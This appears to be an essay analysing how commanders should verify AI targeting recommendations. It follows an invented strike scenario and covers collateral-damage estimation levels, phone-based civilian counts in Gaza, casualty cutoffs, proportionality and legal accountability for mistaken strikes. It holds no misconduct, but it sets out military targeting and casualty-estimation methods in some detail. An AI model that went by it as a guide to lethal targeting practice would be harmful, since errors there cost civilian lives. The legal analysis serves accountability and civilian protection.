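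1. **Source and date.** She asks where the data came from and how old they are. The call records run up to yesterday, but the register that links the number to the man's name is fourteen months old.
2. **Reasons for the flag.** The screen lists calls to three numbers that fighters use, and night journeys to a weapons store. An analyst sorts these by date and finds that both stopped five weeks ago.
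3. **A separate source.** She needs evidence that does not depend on the phone. Her staff compare the drone video with an old photograph of the fighter, but the picture is too coarse to settle the matter. An officer calls an informant who knows the street and gets no answer.
4. **Signs of civilian use.** For the past five weeks the phone has spent every weekday morning at a building that the map marks as a school. A second camera finds children's clothes drying on the roof of the house.
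5. **A renewed check before release.** If she still intended to strike, somebody would have to confirm in the last seconds that the man was inside, that no one else had arrived and that no new report had come in. This check serves the duty to cancel in Article 57(2)(b).
6. **A recorded reason.** She writes down why she accepted or rejected the recommendation.

In this version she rejects the recommendation. All the evidence that the man is a fighter comes from the phone, and the break five weeks ago suggests that the phone has a new owner. She keeps a camera on him and asks the intelligence staff to correct the register so that the system does not flag him again tomorrow.

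The result could easily have been different if another drone had filmed the same man carrying rocket tubes into the house the night before. That would be direct evidence of his part in the fighting, so the age of the register would hardly matter. She would still have to weigh the harm to the three civilians, look for a way to spare them and check the house again before release.

The record matters most after the strike, when the ICRC wants reviews to examine how people responded to a system's outputs as well as whether the outputs were right. A force that records only the recommendations it accepts cannot learn how often its officers overruled the system, or whether they were right to. Governments have been slow to commit even to basic record-keeping. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states represented at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its recommendations,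 which included documenting decisions so that accountability for automated weapons stays traceable.

A record can also count against the commander. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the legality of an attack depends partly on whether she knew, or should have known, of the risk of harm. If the screen showed her that the register was fourteen months old and she struck without asking about it, she could hardly claim she did not know of the risk. If it did not show the date, the question would be whether a reasonable officer would have asked for it.

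### Planned strikes, emergencies and fleeting targets

For planned strikes, the staff may have days or weeks, so the objection that nobody can do all this under fire is weak. They can complete the first four steps before the file reaches the commander, and can keep looking if they find no separate source. Only the last check has to be quick, and it has to cover more than the target's location, because a building that was a barracks when the staff approved the target may have become a shelter by the day of the attack.

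In an emergency the commander has less time, but the enemy's conduct often provides direct evidence of an attack. Soldiers under attack may see gunfire from a particular window, and radar can trace a rocket back to its launcher. The commander therefore depends much less on proxy features. The full procedure would be impracticable, and the law does not require it.

The objection is stronger when a program predicts an attack that nobody has seen. Suppose it flags a car as a bomb headed for a crowded market, and the only feasible check is a brief look through one camera. Waiting for a second source could lead to more civilian deaths than acting on a false alarm. Under Wolf's reading of feasibility, the commander could skip the slower checks. Whether she may then fire depends on how much she knows about the program's accuracy with cars like this one, so a strict rule of independent verification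 is wrong in at least some cases.

The house is a different kind of urgent case because nothing suggests that the man is about to attack anyone. If the commander waits, she may miss the chance to kill a fighter, which is a real military loss, but she can keep looking for him. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at certain points to give people time to think. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances but insists that it is "not infinitely elastic", particularly when a force's own methods have created the rush.

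### Opaque systems and ordinary informants

Some systems cannot give reasons for a flag, which seems to make the second of the six steps impossible. A commander can still treat their output as tips, which may justify moving a camera or asking an informant about the man, but the evidence for a strike has to come from elsewhere. Human Rights Watch would go further and suspend the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions. A suspension seems unnecessary where the other evidence is sufficient by itself. The case for one is stronger where tips arrive faster than staff can investigate them, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the pace and scale of AI recommendations make them hard to verify independently under time pressure.

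Defenders of ordinary reliance also complain of a double standard, since officers sometimes act on an informant's word without a second source. But the duty to verify covers informants too, so an army that acts on unchecked rumours also has a legal problem. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote, in a passage that Wolf quotes, that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets. Software also repeats its faults, which is another reason to be stricter with it.

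The complaint is stronger if an armed force has measured a system under current conditions and found it more accurate than its analysts. It would then be odd to require a second source for the system's recommendations but not for the analysts' less accurate ones. A more consistent rule would depend on the target. If only indirect signs connect a person with the enemy, the commander should seek a separate source whether the name came from a program or an informant. If the target is a rocket launcher in plain view, she may need much less corroboration.

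Some armed forces reply that they already verify recommendations independently, at a later stage. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, says that Israel uses AI only in the early gathering of intelligence, and that later stages include corroboration, oversight and review by legal advisers. As described, this is close to what the ICRC recommends, but its value as verification depends on what information the later reviewers receive. If a legal adviser receives only the system's output and two summaries of it, she can check whether a fighter in a particular house would be a lawful target, but not whether the man in the house is a fighter.

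## Casualty estimates, and the view that the weighing cannot be delegated

After the staff identify the man, the commander still needs to know how many civilians the strike would kill. The software also estimates this number, and she has as much reason to check it as to check the man's identity. People who hold the third view would accept that estimate from a system, but not a verdict that the strike is proportionate.

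### How analysts build an estimate

A casualty estimate depends on the weapon, the structure of the buildings near the target, the number of people in them and the time of day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains how US staff combine these factors. The Pentagon has issued newer versions, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same five levels of analysis. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material.

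Analysts start with the weapon. Reference tables give each one a collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians is too high to accept without further analysis. The radius covers the reach of the blast and fragments plus an allowance for error, because a bomb may miss its aiming point and the aiming point may itself be slightly wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of bombs land within 6 metres of the aiming point, and 90 per cent of targets lie within 8 metres of their recorded position. The method combines the two errors as

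√(6² + 8²) = 10 metres.

The analyst draws the radius around the target and looks for civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level of analysis, where a different weapon or stricter limits on its use may shrink the radius.

| Level | What the analyst does | Risk the method tolerates |
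|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Applies one large radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon | Under a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to a person standing in the open |
| 2. General analysis | Checks whether precision-guided weapons in general would avoid the civilian buildings | The same |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Compares particular bombs and shells and ways of delivering them | The same |
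| 4. Refined analysis | Examines how nearby buildings would withstand the blast, with bombs set to explode underground or inside the target | Under 1 per cent structural damage to those buildings |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates the number of civilian casualties | None set; the commander must weigh the number |

A strike with a low estimate can still hurt people. If thirty people stood just outside the radius at Level 1, each with a risk a little under 10 per cent, the strike would seriously wound nearly three of them on average. Only Level 5 produces an estimated number of casualties, so many strikes can go ahead without one. But the analyst must always go to Level 5 for targets that also serve civilians.

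At that level the analyst multiplies the number of people likely to be in the affected part of each building by the share of them the weapon would kill or injure. Suppose the house next door has 200 square metres of floor, the population tables give 4 people per 100 square metres at night and 1 by day, and the weapon would kill or injure half of them. The estimate is then 4 casualties at night and 1 by day. For a school, the estimate would be higher by day. The building's structure matters because the method assumes that people indoors suffer mainly from falling masonry and debris. If the neighbouring buildings differ, the analyst may use the nearest or the weakest, and using the weakest can give a higher estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to tell the commander which assumptions they made.

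The commander watching the house might not get the full analysis in ten minutes. Under time pressure, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a field estimate, usually by voice and without Level 4. The 2015 instruction calls this a "degraded mode" that creates more risk. A program that could run all five levels in seconds would be an improvement, though it would rely on the same tables and assumptions. The syllabus has one hour on automated estimation, after the examinations, and does not test it.

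### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the house, and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passers-by and drivers. Its tables are based on rolling ground and soft soil, but the effects can reach much further on flat, open terrain. If the newest imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst has to warn the commander of the added risk.

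Some assumptions are harder to notice. At Level 4, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend artillery shells that burst in the air, because these do less damage to buildings and the method assumes that civilians have taken cover indoors. The same shells are more dangerous to anyone still outside. A commander who sees only the final estimate would not know that it assumes civilians are indoors.

The method starts with positive identification of the target, and the analysis stops without it. According to a footnote citing feedback from operations, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets, an error that the casualty estimate cannot reveal.

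### What a cutoff decides

Where a numerical casualty cutoff is set, it determines who may approve the strike. The last of the five questions that US staff must answer before an attack combines two matters that need separate answers: whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the decision has to go to a higher command. Suppose the cutoff is 10. A strike that would kill two civilians to destroy an empty lorry is within the commander's authority, but she should probably refuse it as disproportionate. A strike that would kill fifteen to stop a rocket attack on a city might be lawful, but she has to refer it to her superior, whose approval would not make it lawful if the harm were excessive.

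Armed forces have set cutoffs at very different levels. The US reportedly used a cutoff of thirty expected civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero in other operations, where even one expected death needed senior approval. Its cutoffs against Islamic State varied with the type of target and the density of the surrounding area. The Pentagon had dropped such cutoffs from its doctrine by 2018, but they have continued to influence US allies.

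A cutoff also makes small differences between estimates matter. If the analyst gets 9 by using the nearest building and 12 by using the weakest, the choice of building determines whether the commander may approve the strike herself. An officer in a hurry has a reason to prefer the 9. The commander should therefore be most careful with estimates that fall just below her limit.

### Counting people by their phones

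The number of people present is often the hardest part of a casualty estimate, especially after an evacuation. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that the Israeli military estimated this number in Gaza with software that combined image recognition on drone footage with a count of smartphones connecting to cell towers. One soldier described the formula his unit used for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in the north. Analysts divided the number of people in a district, estimated from the phones, by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, the display showed green and the file could go to a commander. A block of flats that housed 40 people before the war could therefore show green with ten people still inside.

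The soldier thought the analysis was far too simple. It made no allowance for phones that were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones. The military replied that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate.

Alon Sapir explains the method more fully in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a summer 2025 article in Just Security. The military divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks, and compares current phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with use before the war. If use has halved, the military assumes that half the residents have left and applies the same rate to every building, so a house where ten people lived is counted as having five. The New York Times had earlier found that the military often relied on this "crude statistical model" instead of extensive surveillance of the building, according to AAP.

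In September 2024, Human Rights Watch concluded that cell-tower data was unlikely to show where people were with enough accuracy. Israel had cut the power lines, Gaza's only power station had run out of fuel, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network, so a phone going offline was poor evidence that its owner had left. Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website, including population figures for each of the 620 blocks that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used the data. If planners did use it to project civilian harm, they started from an outdated population count and relied on an unreliable phone network to estimate what share of people remained.

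More recent testimony suggests that the problem continued. In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025), two Israeli intelligence sources described tables that marked an area green when the model estimated that 0 to 20 per cent of its population remained. One of them said that the whole part of Khan Younis where he was working was marked green, although it clearly had not emptied. In such an area, a house with ten residents before the war would count as having two. At one school, a strike killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. Both sources are anonymous, and a single school cannot establish how often the estimates were wrong. But their account agrees with those given to other newspapers, and an undercount is the error one would expect from the method.

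Even an accurate count for a whole sector can give the wrong number for one house. Suppose a street has ten houses with ten residents each, and 80 people leave. The model estimates two people per house. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the remaining 20 may all be in two houses. The army also chooses a house to bomb because it believes someone is inside. That house is therefore more likely than its neighbours to be one where the family stayed, and it could hold ten people. The error would be smaller if fighters had stayed behind after sending their families away, but planners could find that out only by looking at the house.

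Sapir argues that Israel had a legal duty to check visually for civilians before a strike. Cameras and drones covered the whole territory and could watch almost any building within minutes, so a visual check was usually feasible outside emergencies. He accepts that, for many strikes, the military might rightly answer that it could not check every house in the first weeks and that a statistical estimate was better than none. But he does not accept that this justifies a general practice of relying on such estimates. He cites the Israeli commission that investigated the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh, in which 14 bystanders also died. It found that the attack might not have gone ahead if the planners had put enough resources into examining the expected harm to civilians.

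### Eight people or sixteen

An invented example shows how such an error can affect a commander's decision. Sensors detect four phones in a building, not counting the target's. The model counts two people per phone, roughly the average for Gaza, which had 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war and a little over two million people. It therefore estimates that 8 civilians are in the building. The planned bomb would bring down the whole building, so the screen shows 8 expected deaths. That is below the commander's cutoff of 10, so she may approve the strike herself.

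However, the district lost power the day before, and about half of its phones have gone silent. If the same is true in this building, there are eight phones in it and the better estimate is 16 civilians. With *d* phones detected, *k* people per phone and a share *s* of phones still working, the estimate is

*dk* / *s*.

If every phone works, this gives 4 × 2 / 1 = 8, and if half of them work, it gives 4 × 2 / 0.5 = 16. The result exceeds 10 when *s* is below 0.8. So if the commander has good reason to think that more than a fifth of the phones are dead, the decision belongs to her superiors, even if she does not know the exact number.

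The estimate of 16 people is uncertain. If each phone has an even chance of working, sensors would detect exactly four phones about 27 per cent of the time if the building held eight, and about 12 per cent of the time if it held twelve. Twelve phones would mean 24 people, so there could easily be that many in the building.

The commander could have found the problem by asking when the sensors counted and how the model accounts for phones that are off. She should also have asked for a range. "Between 8 and 24, most likely about 16" would have made it obvious that she could not rely on being under the cutoff. Finally, she should have asked how earlier estimates of this kind compared with the actual deaths. If strikes in districts without power had killed twice as many people as predicted, she would have had a reason to double the 8 even if nobody could explain the error.

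If she knew about the power cut and approved the strike based on the estimate of 8 deaths, she would find it hard to argue that she had used the available information reasonably. The higher figure means that a more senior officer must decide and must weigh the advantage against about 16 deaths, but it does not automatically make the strike unlawful.

### Why a recommendation cannot replace the weighing

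Better data could correct the estimate from 8 deaths to 16, but it could not settle whether 16 would be excessive. On the third view, that judgment cannot be delegated. Taylor Woodcock, who later wrote with Dorsey about the Minab school strike, set out the legal argument in 2023. Woodcock distinguishes systems that supply information, such as the number of civilians in an area, from systems that recommend a decision, and argues that the second kind is unfit for assessing proportionality.

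The argument starts from the premise that proportionality is an open standard. Applying it takes judgment about the circumstances of each attack, whereas anyone with a measuring device can apply a speed limit. A machine-learning system would assess a new strike by its resemblance to the cases it was trained on, and might rely on legally irrelevant features. Civilian lives and military advantage also have no common unit. Officers learn what is reasonable through training, experience and the shared practice of their profession, and Woodcock doubts that a statistical model can reproduce this. Woodcock also makes the moral argument that the assessment involves valuing human life, which a machine cannot do.

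Parts of this argument are out of date. Language models can now read an account of a single strike and discuss the considerations on both sides, so the claim that software can only match a case to a statistical pattern is no longer convincing. People also lack a common unit for the weighing, and they still reach decisions. The moral argument may explain why many people want a human to decide, but the legal test concerns what a reasonable commander would have decided, regardless of what that commander felt.

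A stronger reason is that nobody can check whether a given number of deaths was too many. Engineers training a system to recommend whether a strike is proportionate would therefore have to rely on officers' or lawyers' judgments of earlier strikes. If those people had been too willing to accept civilian deaths, the system would recommend strikes that kill too many civilians, and it would still score very well when tested against their judgments. A commander who followed it would be adopting their standard without knowing who they were or what they had been fighting for.

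Human legal advisers also tell commanders whether they think a strike is proportionate, and nobody considers that improper. The commander can ask for the adviser's reasons and disagree with them, and she remains responsible for the result. Software that gives reasons could play a similar part, particularly if it raised objections the staff had missed. Woodcock is right that such a recommendation cannot replace the commander's own judgment, but too strict if the position rules out any use of one. One test is to ask the commander why the military advantage justified the expected deaths. If she can answer only that the system rated the strike proportionate, she has not made the assessment. It would help if she formed a provisional view before seeing the rating.

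### Harms that are hard to count

Dorsey worries about numbers even when no system recommends a decision. In Dorsey's view, AI is the latest step in a longer trend in which armed forces turn legal and ethical judgments into thresholds, such as the casualty cutoff, and statistical models. Dorsey fears that humanitarian concerns will get less attention if they do not fit the model.

The trend goes back at least to the Vietnam War, when the US used the computerised Hamlet Evaluation System to score how far villages were under government control. The scores were precise, but many came from subjective or manipulated reports. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, for the mistake of measuring what one can and treating the rest as unimportant.

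In targeting, deaths are the easiest harm to count. Suppose two strikes have the same estimate of three deaths, but one would also break the pipe that supplies water to a clinic. If the display shows only deaths, the strikes look equal. A commander could approve many strikes with low casualty estimates and still leave a town without water. Among the trends in civilian harm it examines, *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026) puts first the damage to infrastructure and services that civilians depend on.

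Uncounted harms differ in legal weight. The proportionality rule covers damage to civilian objects, so a commander who ignores the broken pipe may break the law. Many lawyers would also count the illness that predictably follows. It is less clear how far mental harm counts as injury. The rule does not mention lost income or displacement, and a commander who ignores lost income has more probably fallen short of good policy than broken the law.

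A figure on a screen plausibly draws attention away from everything else, but measuring the effect would take experiments with commanders. Officers without any figures might forget the clinic too. A simple remedy would be to list the other expected harms beside the number, using words for those that can't be quantified.

### The case for explicit numbers

Defenders of quantification reply that unaided judgment is also inconsistent, as the research mentioned in Quebec suggests, and can be badly wrong. Sapir cites the Second World War, when Allied intelligence reports put German tank production at 1,400 a month. Statisticians using serial numbers from captured tanks estimated 246, and German records later showed that the figure was 245. Unlike the phone counts in Gaza, though, the serial numbers came from the tanks themselves and were not affected by power cuts.

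A numerical estimate can also be shown to be wrong. If an officer writes only that "few civilians" are present, nobody can later measure the error. But when a force's estimates for 40 strikes add up to 60 deaths and investigators count 180, its method is underestimating deaths by a factor of three, and the force can correct it or stop using it. Defense Daily quotes the argument that checking the US model could reveal both overestimates, which rule out strikes needlessly, and underestimates, which a recalibration could fix.

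Even cutoffs have defenders among people who work to protect civilians. Sarah Holewinski, then head of Human Rights Watch's Washington office and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that without a cutoff or something like it there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable casualties. Prompting that conversation is a cutoff's proper purpose, because when a limit sends a decision to a more senior officer, at least one more person has to think about it.

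These are good reasons to keep the estimates, but weaker reasons to let a machine do the weighing. An audit could reveal that one commander accepted five expected deaths to kill a driver while another refused to accept two to kill a bomb-maker. The force could then ask both to explain, but it could not determine from the figures which of them was right, and a system that treated every case alike might be consistently too permissive. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains that the law requires each attack to be assessed separately, so overall totals do not settle whether a particular strike was legal either.

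An audit also requires someone to count the dead. According to the Just Security article, the Israeli military rarely tried to do this even when it reviewed its strikes in Gaza, so its officers could not learn how accurate the phone model was. The two sources who spoke to +972 Magazine said the military made no such assessments. A commander with ten minutes can ask how past estimates compared with outcomes, but she will get an answer only if her armed force has kept a record.

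## The view that the main duty lies with the armed force, not the commander

Only the armed force can keep that record. The force also chose the software, decided how thoroughly to test it and employs the people who update its data. Supporters of the fourth view therefore place the main duty on the force. They still expect the commander to think, but they believe an inquiry into her last ten minutes will usually miss the decisions that made the mistake likely.

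Crootof (2026), an American law professor, makes this argument about the United States in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She wrote it after the strike on the Minab school, when commentators were asking whether a language model had helped choose the target. She thinks it would be wrong to blame the technology even if it played a part, because the Pentagon's process for selecting targets was already deeply flawed. US strikes in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Crootof says that in both cases operators took ambiguous information as evidence that the target was lawful.

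Crootof also cites evidence that a force can make fewer such mistakes. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. They also found that special operations succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people for it. She writes that the department has since scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Nobody can know whether the programme would have prevented the Minab strike, but no officer in an operations centre could have replaced it.

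David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said of Gaza in May 2024 that people set the rules of engagement. If things were going wrong, he said, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning" (Harding, *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*). This overstates the case, since machines do malfunction. But a program that works exactly as designed will still list many civilians if officials have set its threshold too low.

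### How blame settles on one person, or on nobody

The last person to approve a strike is the easiest to blame. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) compares targeting with aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but blame for accidents still fell mainly on the pilot. She sees the same pattern in some cases involving self-driving cars, and fears that courts will treat the operators of targeting systems the same way. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with such a system.

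The blame may also fall on nobody. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examine the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. In a passage that Bo quotes, they describe how everyone involved in a strike can find an excuse. The analyst feels that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander believes the information was good. After the Kunduz strike, the military disciplined sixteen people but brought no criminal charges. Hathaway and Khan add that investigators treat each incident separately, so a single fault that causes twenty bad strikes can look like a series of unrelated accidents.

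### What a commander cannot do alone

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's model at 2.47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. The commander has never met the people who studied the target and was not taught a procedure for this situation. The commander asks a legal adviser whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, improvises a check with the ally's intelligence staff, and authorises a strike that goes well. According to the article, the commander was lucky to have invented the right process.

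Testing is the clearest example of a task such an officer cannot do. If a system gets one recommendation in ten wrong, a commander who acts on twenty recommendations still has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing no errors. If nobody investigates the strikes, she may not hear of the errors that do occur. Testers can measure the error rate and find out where it rises.

The commander cannot keep the databases current either. She can ask how old one entry is, but she can't inspect a national register of targets. Bo (2026) explains in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that planners can set some AI platforms to flag old data and call for newer imagery. Bo argues that if planners relied on such a platform without ensuring that its data were recent, that failure would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. Another article in Lawfare makes a similar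 argument about failing to update no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack.

Staffing also limits how many recommendations the commander can have checked. If a careful check takes half an hour, two analysts working eight-hour shifts can complete 32 a day. When the system produces 100 recommendations a day, the analysts must leave 68 unchecked or cut each check to less than ten minutes. The commander can refuse to act on the unchecked ones, but only her superiors can hire more analysts or slow the system down.

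Users also need training in the system's limits and in automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Training has to be combined with good design. Crootof cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, where a confusing navigation interface led to an accident that killed ten sailors in 2017. A ship's captain can warn the crew about such an interface but doesn't have the power to redesign it.

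Finally, somebody has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Bo notes that states have not agreed on a figure. If each commander chose her own, the danger to civilians would depend on who was on duty. The force can instead set limits for all its commanders, with a much stricter limit for recommendations that may lead to a strike than for those that are only used to point a camera.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, lists what a commander should know before relying on AI for targeting:

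- how many people and objects in the area have a doubtful status;
- how well the system distinguishes military targets from civilian ones;
- how often its data are updated, and how it weighs old information against new;
- how far it leans towards leaving ambiguous targets alone;
- whether it can follow the rules of engagement, for example by excluding schools.

The commander's own staff can answer the first question, but she can answer the others only if developers and testers have done their work and passed on the results. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for training of this kind and for systems that military staff can audit. The US developed the declaration and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024, but West points out that it is not legally binding.

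### Whether the duty to review weapons covers this software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same duty on states outside the treaty, though the US, which is not a party, reviews weapons under its own policy.

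Legal review is hard to apply to decision support systems, since nobody expects a force to review every map or filing system that helps it plan attacks. But a program that selects which names reach a commander may affect who dies more than the choice between two bombs does. It seems sensible to review any system whose output will regularly serve as a reason to attack someone, whatever the force calls it.

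In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele notes the debate over the duty to review under Article 36 but argues that the separate duty to verify targets already requires commanders to assess the reliability of the systems they use. They can hardly do so without test results from their own force.

A review at the time of purchase would also miss problems that arise later. The Cove proposes a fresh review when engineers update, retrain or replace the underlying model, which can happen during a war. On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered an end to its contract with Anthropic, whose language model the military reportedly used in the Maven Smart System, and the dispute went to court. A replacement model could make different mistakes even if the interface stays the same. Even a model that never changes will make new mistakes if its data go out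 of date, so the force has to keep testing the system and maintaining its data for as long as the system is in use.

### Mistakes and the responsibility of the state

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers' conduct counts as the state's even when they exceed their orders. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI changes none of this. It is harder to determine whether a mistaken attack on civilians is a breach at all.

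Pacholska imagines an army base with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing from fighters approach the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and keep walking despite lights and audio warnings. The system flags them as a threat. The commander asks human sentries to look. They wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska argues that if no other check was feasible, this was an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, and the state did not break the rule against attacking civilians, whether the false information came from the machine or the sentries.

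Other lawyers read that rule as objective, so that even a reasonable mistake breaks it. Pacholska finds modest support for the more lenient reading, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which looked for evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians. Both sides can agree that an unreasonable mistake is a violation, because a force that skips a feasible check has breached the duty to verify. For example, *Iran Plane Downing* (2020), an article about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020, concludes that, if the shooting was a mistake, Iran most likely violated the law of war but did not commit a war crime.

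After that incident, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic also wrote about mistakes in the use of lethal force. Gbele cites his later argument that journalists could identify the school in Minab from open sources alone, and concludes that the military could feasibly have done the same. That makes the mistake hard to defend as reasonable, whatever the officer who approved the strike had on her screen.

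If a court considered only what the commander knew, a state could avoid responsibility by keeping its commanders ignorant. The agency that left an old entry in the database is also part of the state, so the state's mistake can be unreasonable even when the commander's is reasonable. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. It is broader than the duty to verify, which binds those who "plan or decide upon" an attack and may not cover the people who maintain a database. Boothby (2026) discusses the duty of constant care in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* when considering whether the strike was a mistake.

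### Mistakes and individual guilt

Criminal liability depends more on the accused person's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. Hathaway and Khan conclude that a commander who honestly believes she is attacking fighters is not guilty of attacking civilians before this court, even if her belief is unreasonable. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, since judges may not accept that she sincerely held an absurd belief. Bo writes that a gross failure to verify a target is not in itself a war crime but can help prove intent or recklessness.

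Recklessness means knowing that a result is possible and accepting the risk. Under the Rome Statute, it is not enough for most war crimes, but the judges in the Galić case held that it was enough for an unlawful attack on civilians. Hathaway and Khan think customary law supports that ruling. They report the legal scholar Jens Ohlin's objection that if recklessness counts as intent, every commander who foresees lawful collateral deaths has intentionally attacked civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate matter. This seems right, because an officer can be reckless about whether her target is a fighter without being reckless about anything else.

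The crime of disproportionate attack at the International Criminal Court also has a higher threshold than the ordinary proportionality rule. Under Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute, the attacker must know that the attack will cause harm that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. A commander who believes a casualty estimate of 8 does not know that 16 people will die. An attack whose expected harm is excessive, but not clearly so, is unlawful but does not amount to this crime. The provision applies only to wars between states, and the Statute has no equivalent for wars against armed groups.

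The court's Elements of Crimes, which help judges interpret the Statute, add that the accused must have made the value judgment about whether the harm would be excessive. Read literally, this requirement would help a commander who left the weighing to a program and never thought about it, which the drafters presumably did not want.

National law can cover cases that the International Criminal Court cannot. The US has not joined the court, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes the argument that Article 92 of the US military code is a more realistic basis for charges. Prosecutors would need to prove that a person had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

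### An officer who follows the procedure

Suppose the commander watching the house follows her force's approved procedure, which requires a score above 90 per cent, video of the man at home and a legal adviser's agreement. The screen marks the phone register as verified, although nobody has updated it for fourteen months. Testers have found that the system misidentifies people with second-hand phones, but headquarters has not told the users. She orders the strike, which kills the schoolteacher and the three other civilians.

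| Who | What they did | Duty they may have breached |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Left the register out of date and marked it verified | Constant care; also verification, if its staff helped plan the strike |
| Headquarters | Kept the system in use without warning users of the fault | Constant care and feasible precautions |
| Legal reviewers | Approved the system without asking how it handled old data | Article 36, if it binds the state and covers the system |
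| Authors of the procedure | Required no evidence of his status apart from the phone | Verification |
| Commander | Followed the procedure and asked nothing further | Verification, if a further check was feasible and a reasonable officer would have made it |

The state would be responsible for any of these breaches, and it would be hard to argue that none occurred. But the approved procedure is good evidence that the commander acted reasonably, though a force cannot waive the duty to verify by writing a weak procedure. If she honestly believed the man was a fighter and had no reason to doubt the register, she would probably not be guilty of a war crime under either the Rome Statute or the recklessness standard.

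Her superiors could also escape liability. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or had reason to know about and failed to prevent or punish. If the commander committed no crime, the doctrine does not apply. Prosecutors would then have to prove that someone at headquarters was personally guilty, perhaps by showing that this person knew about the fault and accepted that civilians would die. A charge of neglecting a duty would be easier to prove.

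West thinks fears of an accountability gap are exaggerated, because command responsibility and state responsibility together cover these cases at least as well as they cover cases involving older weapons. This argument is persuasive for the house, where several people failed, but less so for Pacholska's villagers, whose deaths may involve no breach by anyone. Crootof wants a system that would compensate civilians for such accidents and give armed forces another reason to avoid them.

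### When the commander knows of a defect

Critics worry that this view lets commanders escape responsibility. A commander could blame her force for approving the system, and the force could blame her for approving the strike. She is also the last person who can stop the strike, and fear of punishment may make her more careful. Hathaway and Khan reply that punishing more individuals will not correct errors that come from a faulty system. That is a good reason to correct the system, but it does not excuse a commander who ignores an obvious warning.

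The better reply is that a commander may rely on her force's assurance only while she has no good reason to doubt it. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whom Bo quotes, argues that a soldier is not criminally responsible for deaths from a malfunctioning missile if he did not suspect that it might fail. This defence is much weaker for someone who did suspect it, because a commander who has reasonable doubts about a system must stop using it, as Trabucco and Larsen explained.

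Suppose that a week before the strike another officer told her the system had twice flagged men who had just bought second-hand phones. She would then need separate evidence of the man's status, and without it she should not strike him. If she struck without seeking that evidence, following the approved procedure would no longer make her mistake reasonable, and a court that treats recklessness as enough for guilt might convict her. The International Criminal Court could still acquit her if it accepted that she sincerely believed he was a fighter.

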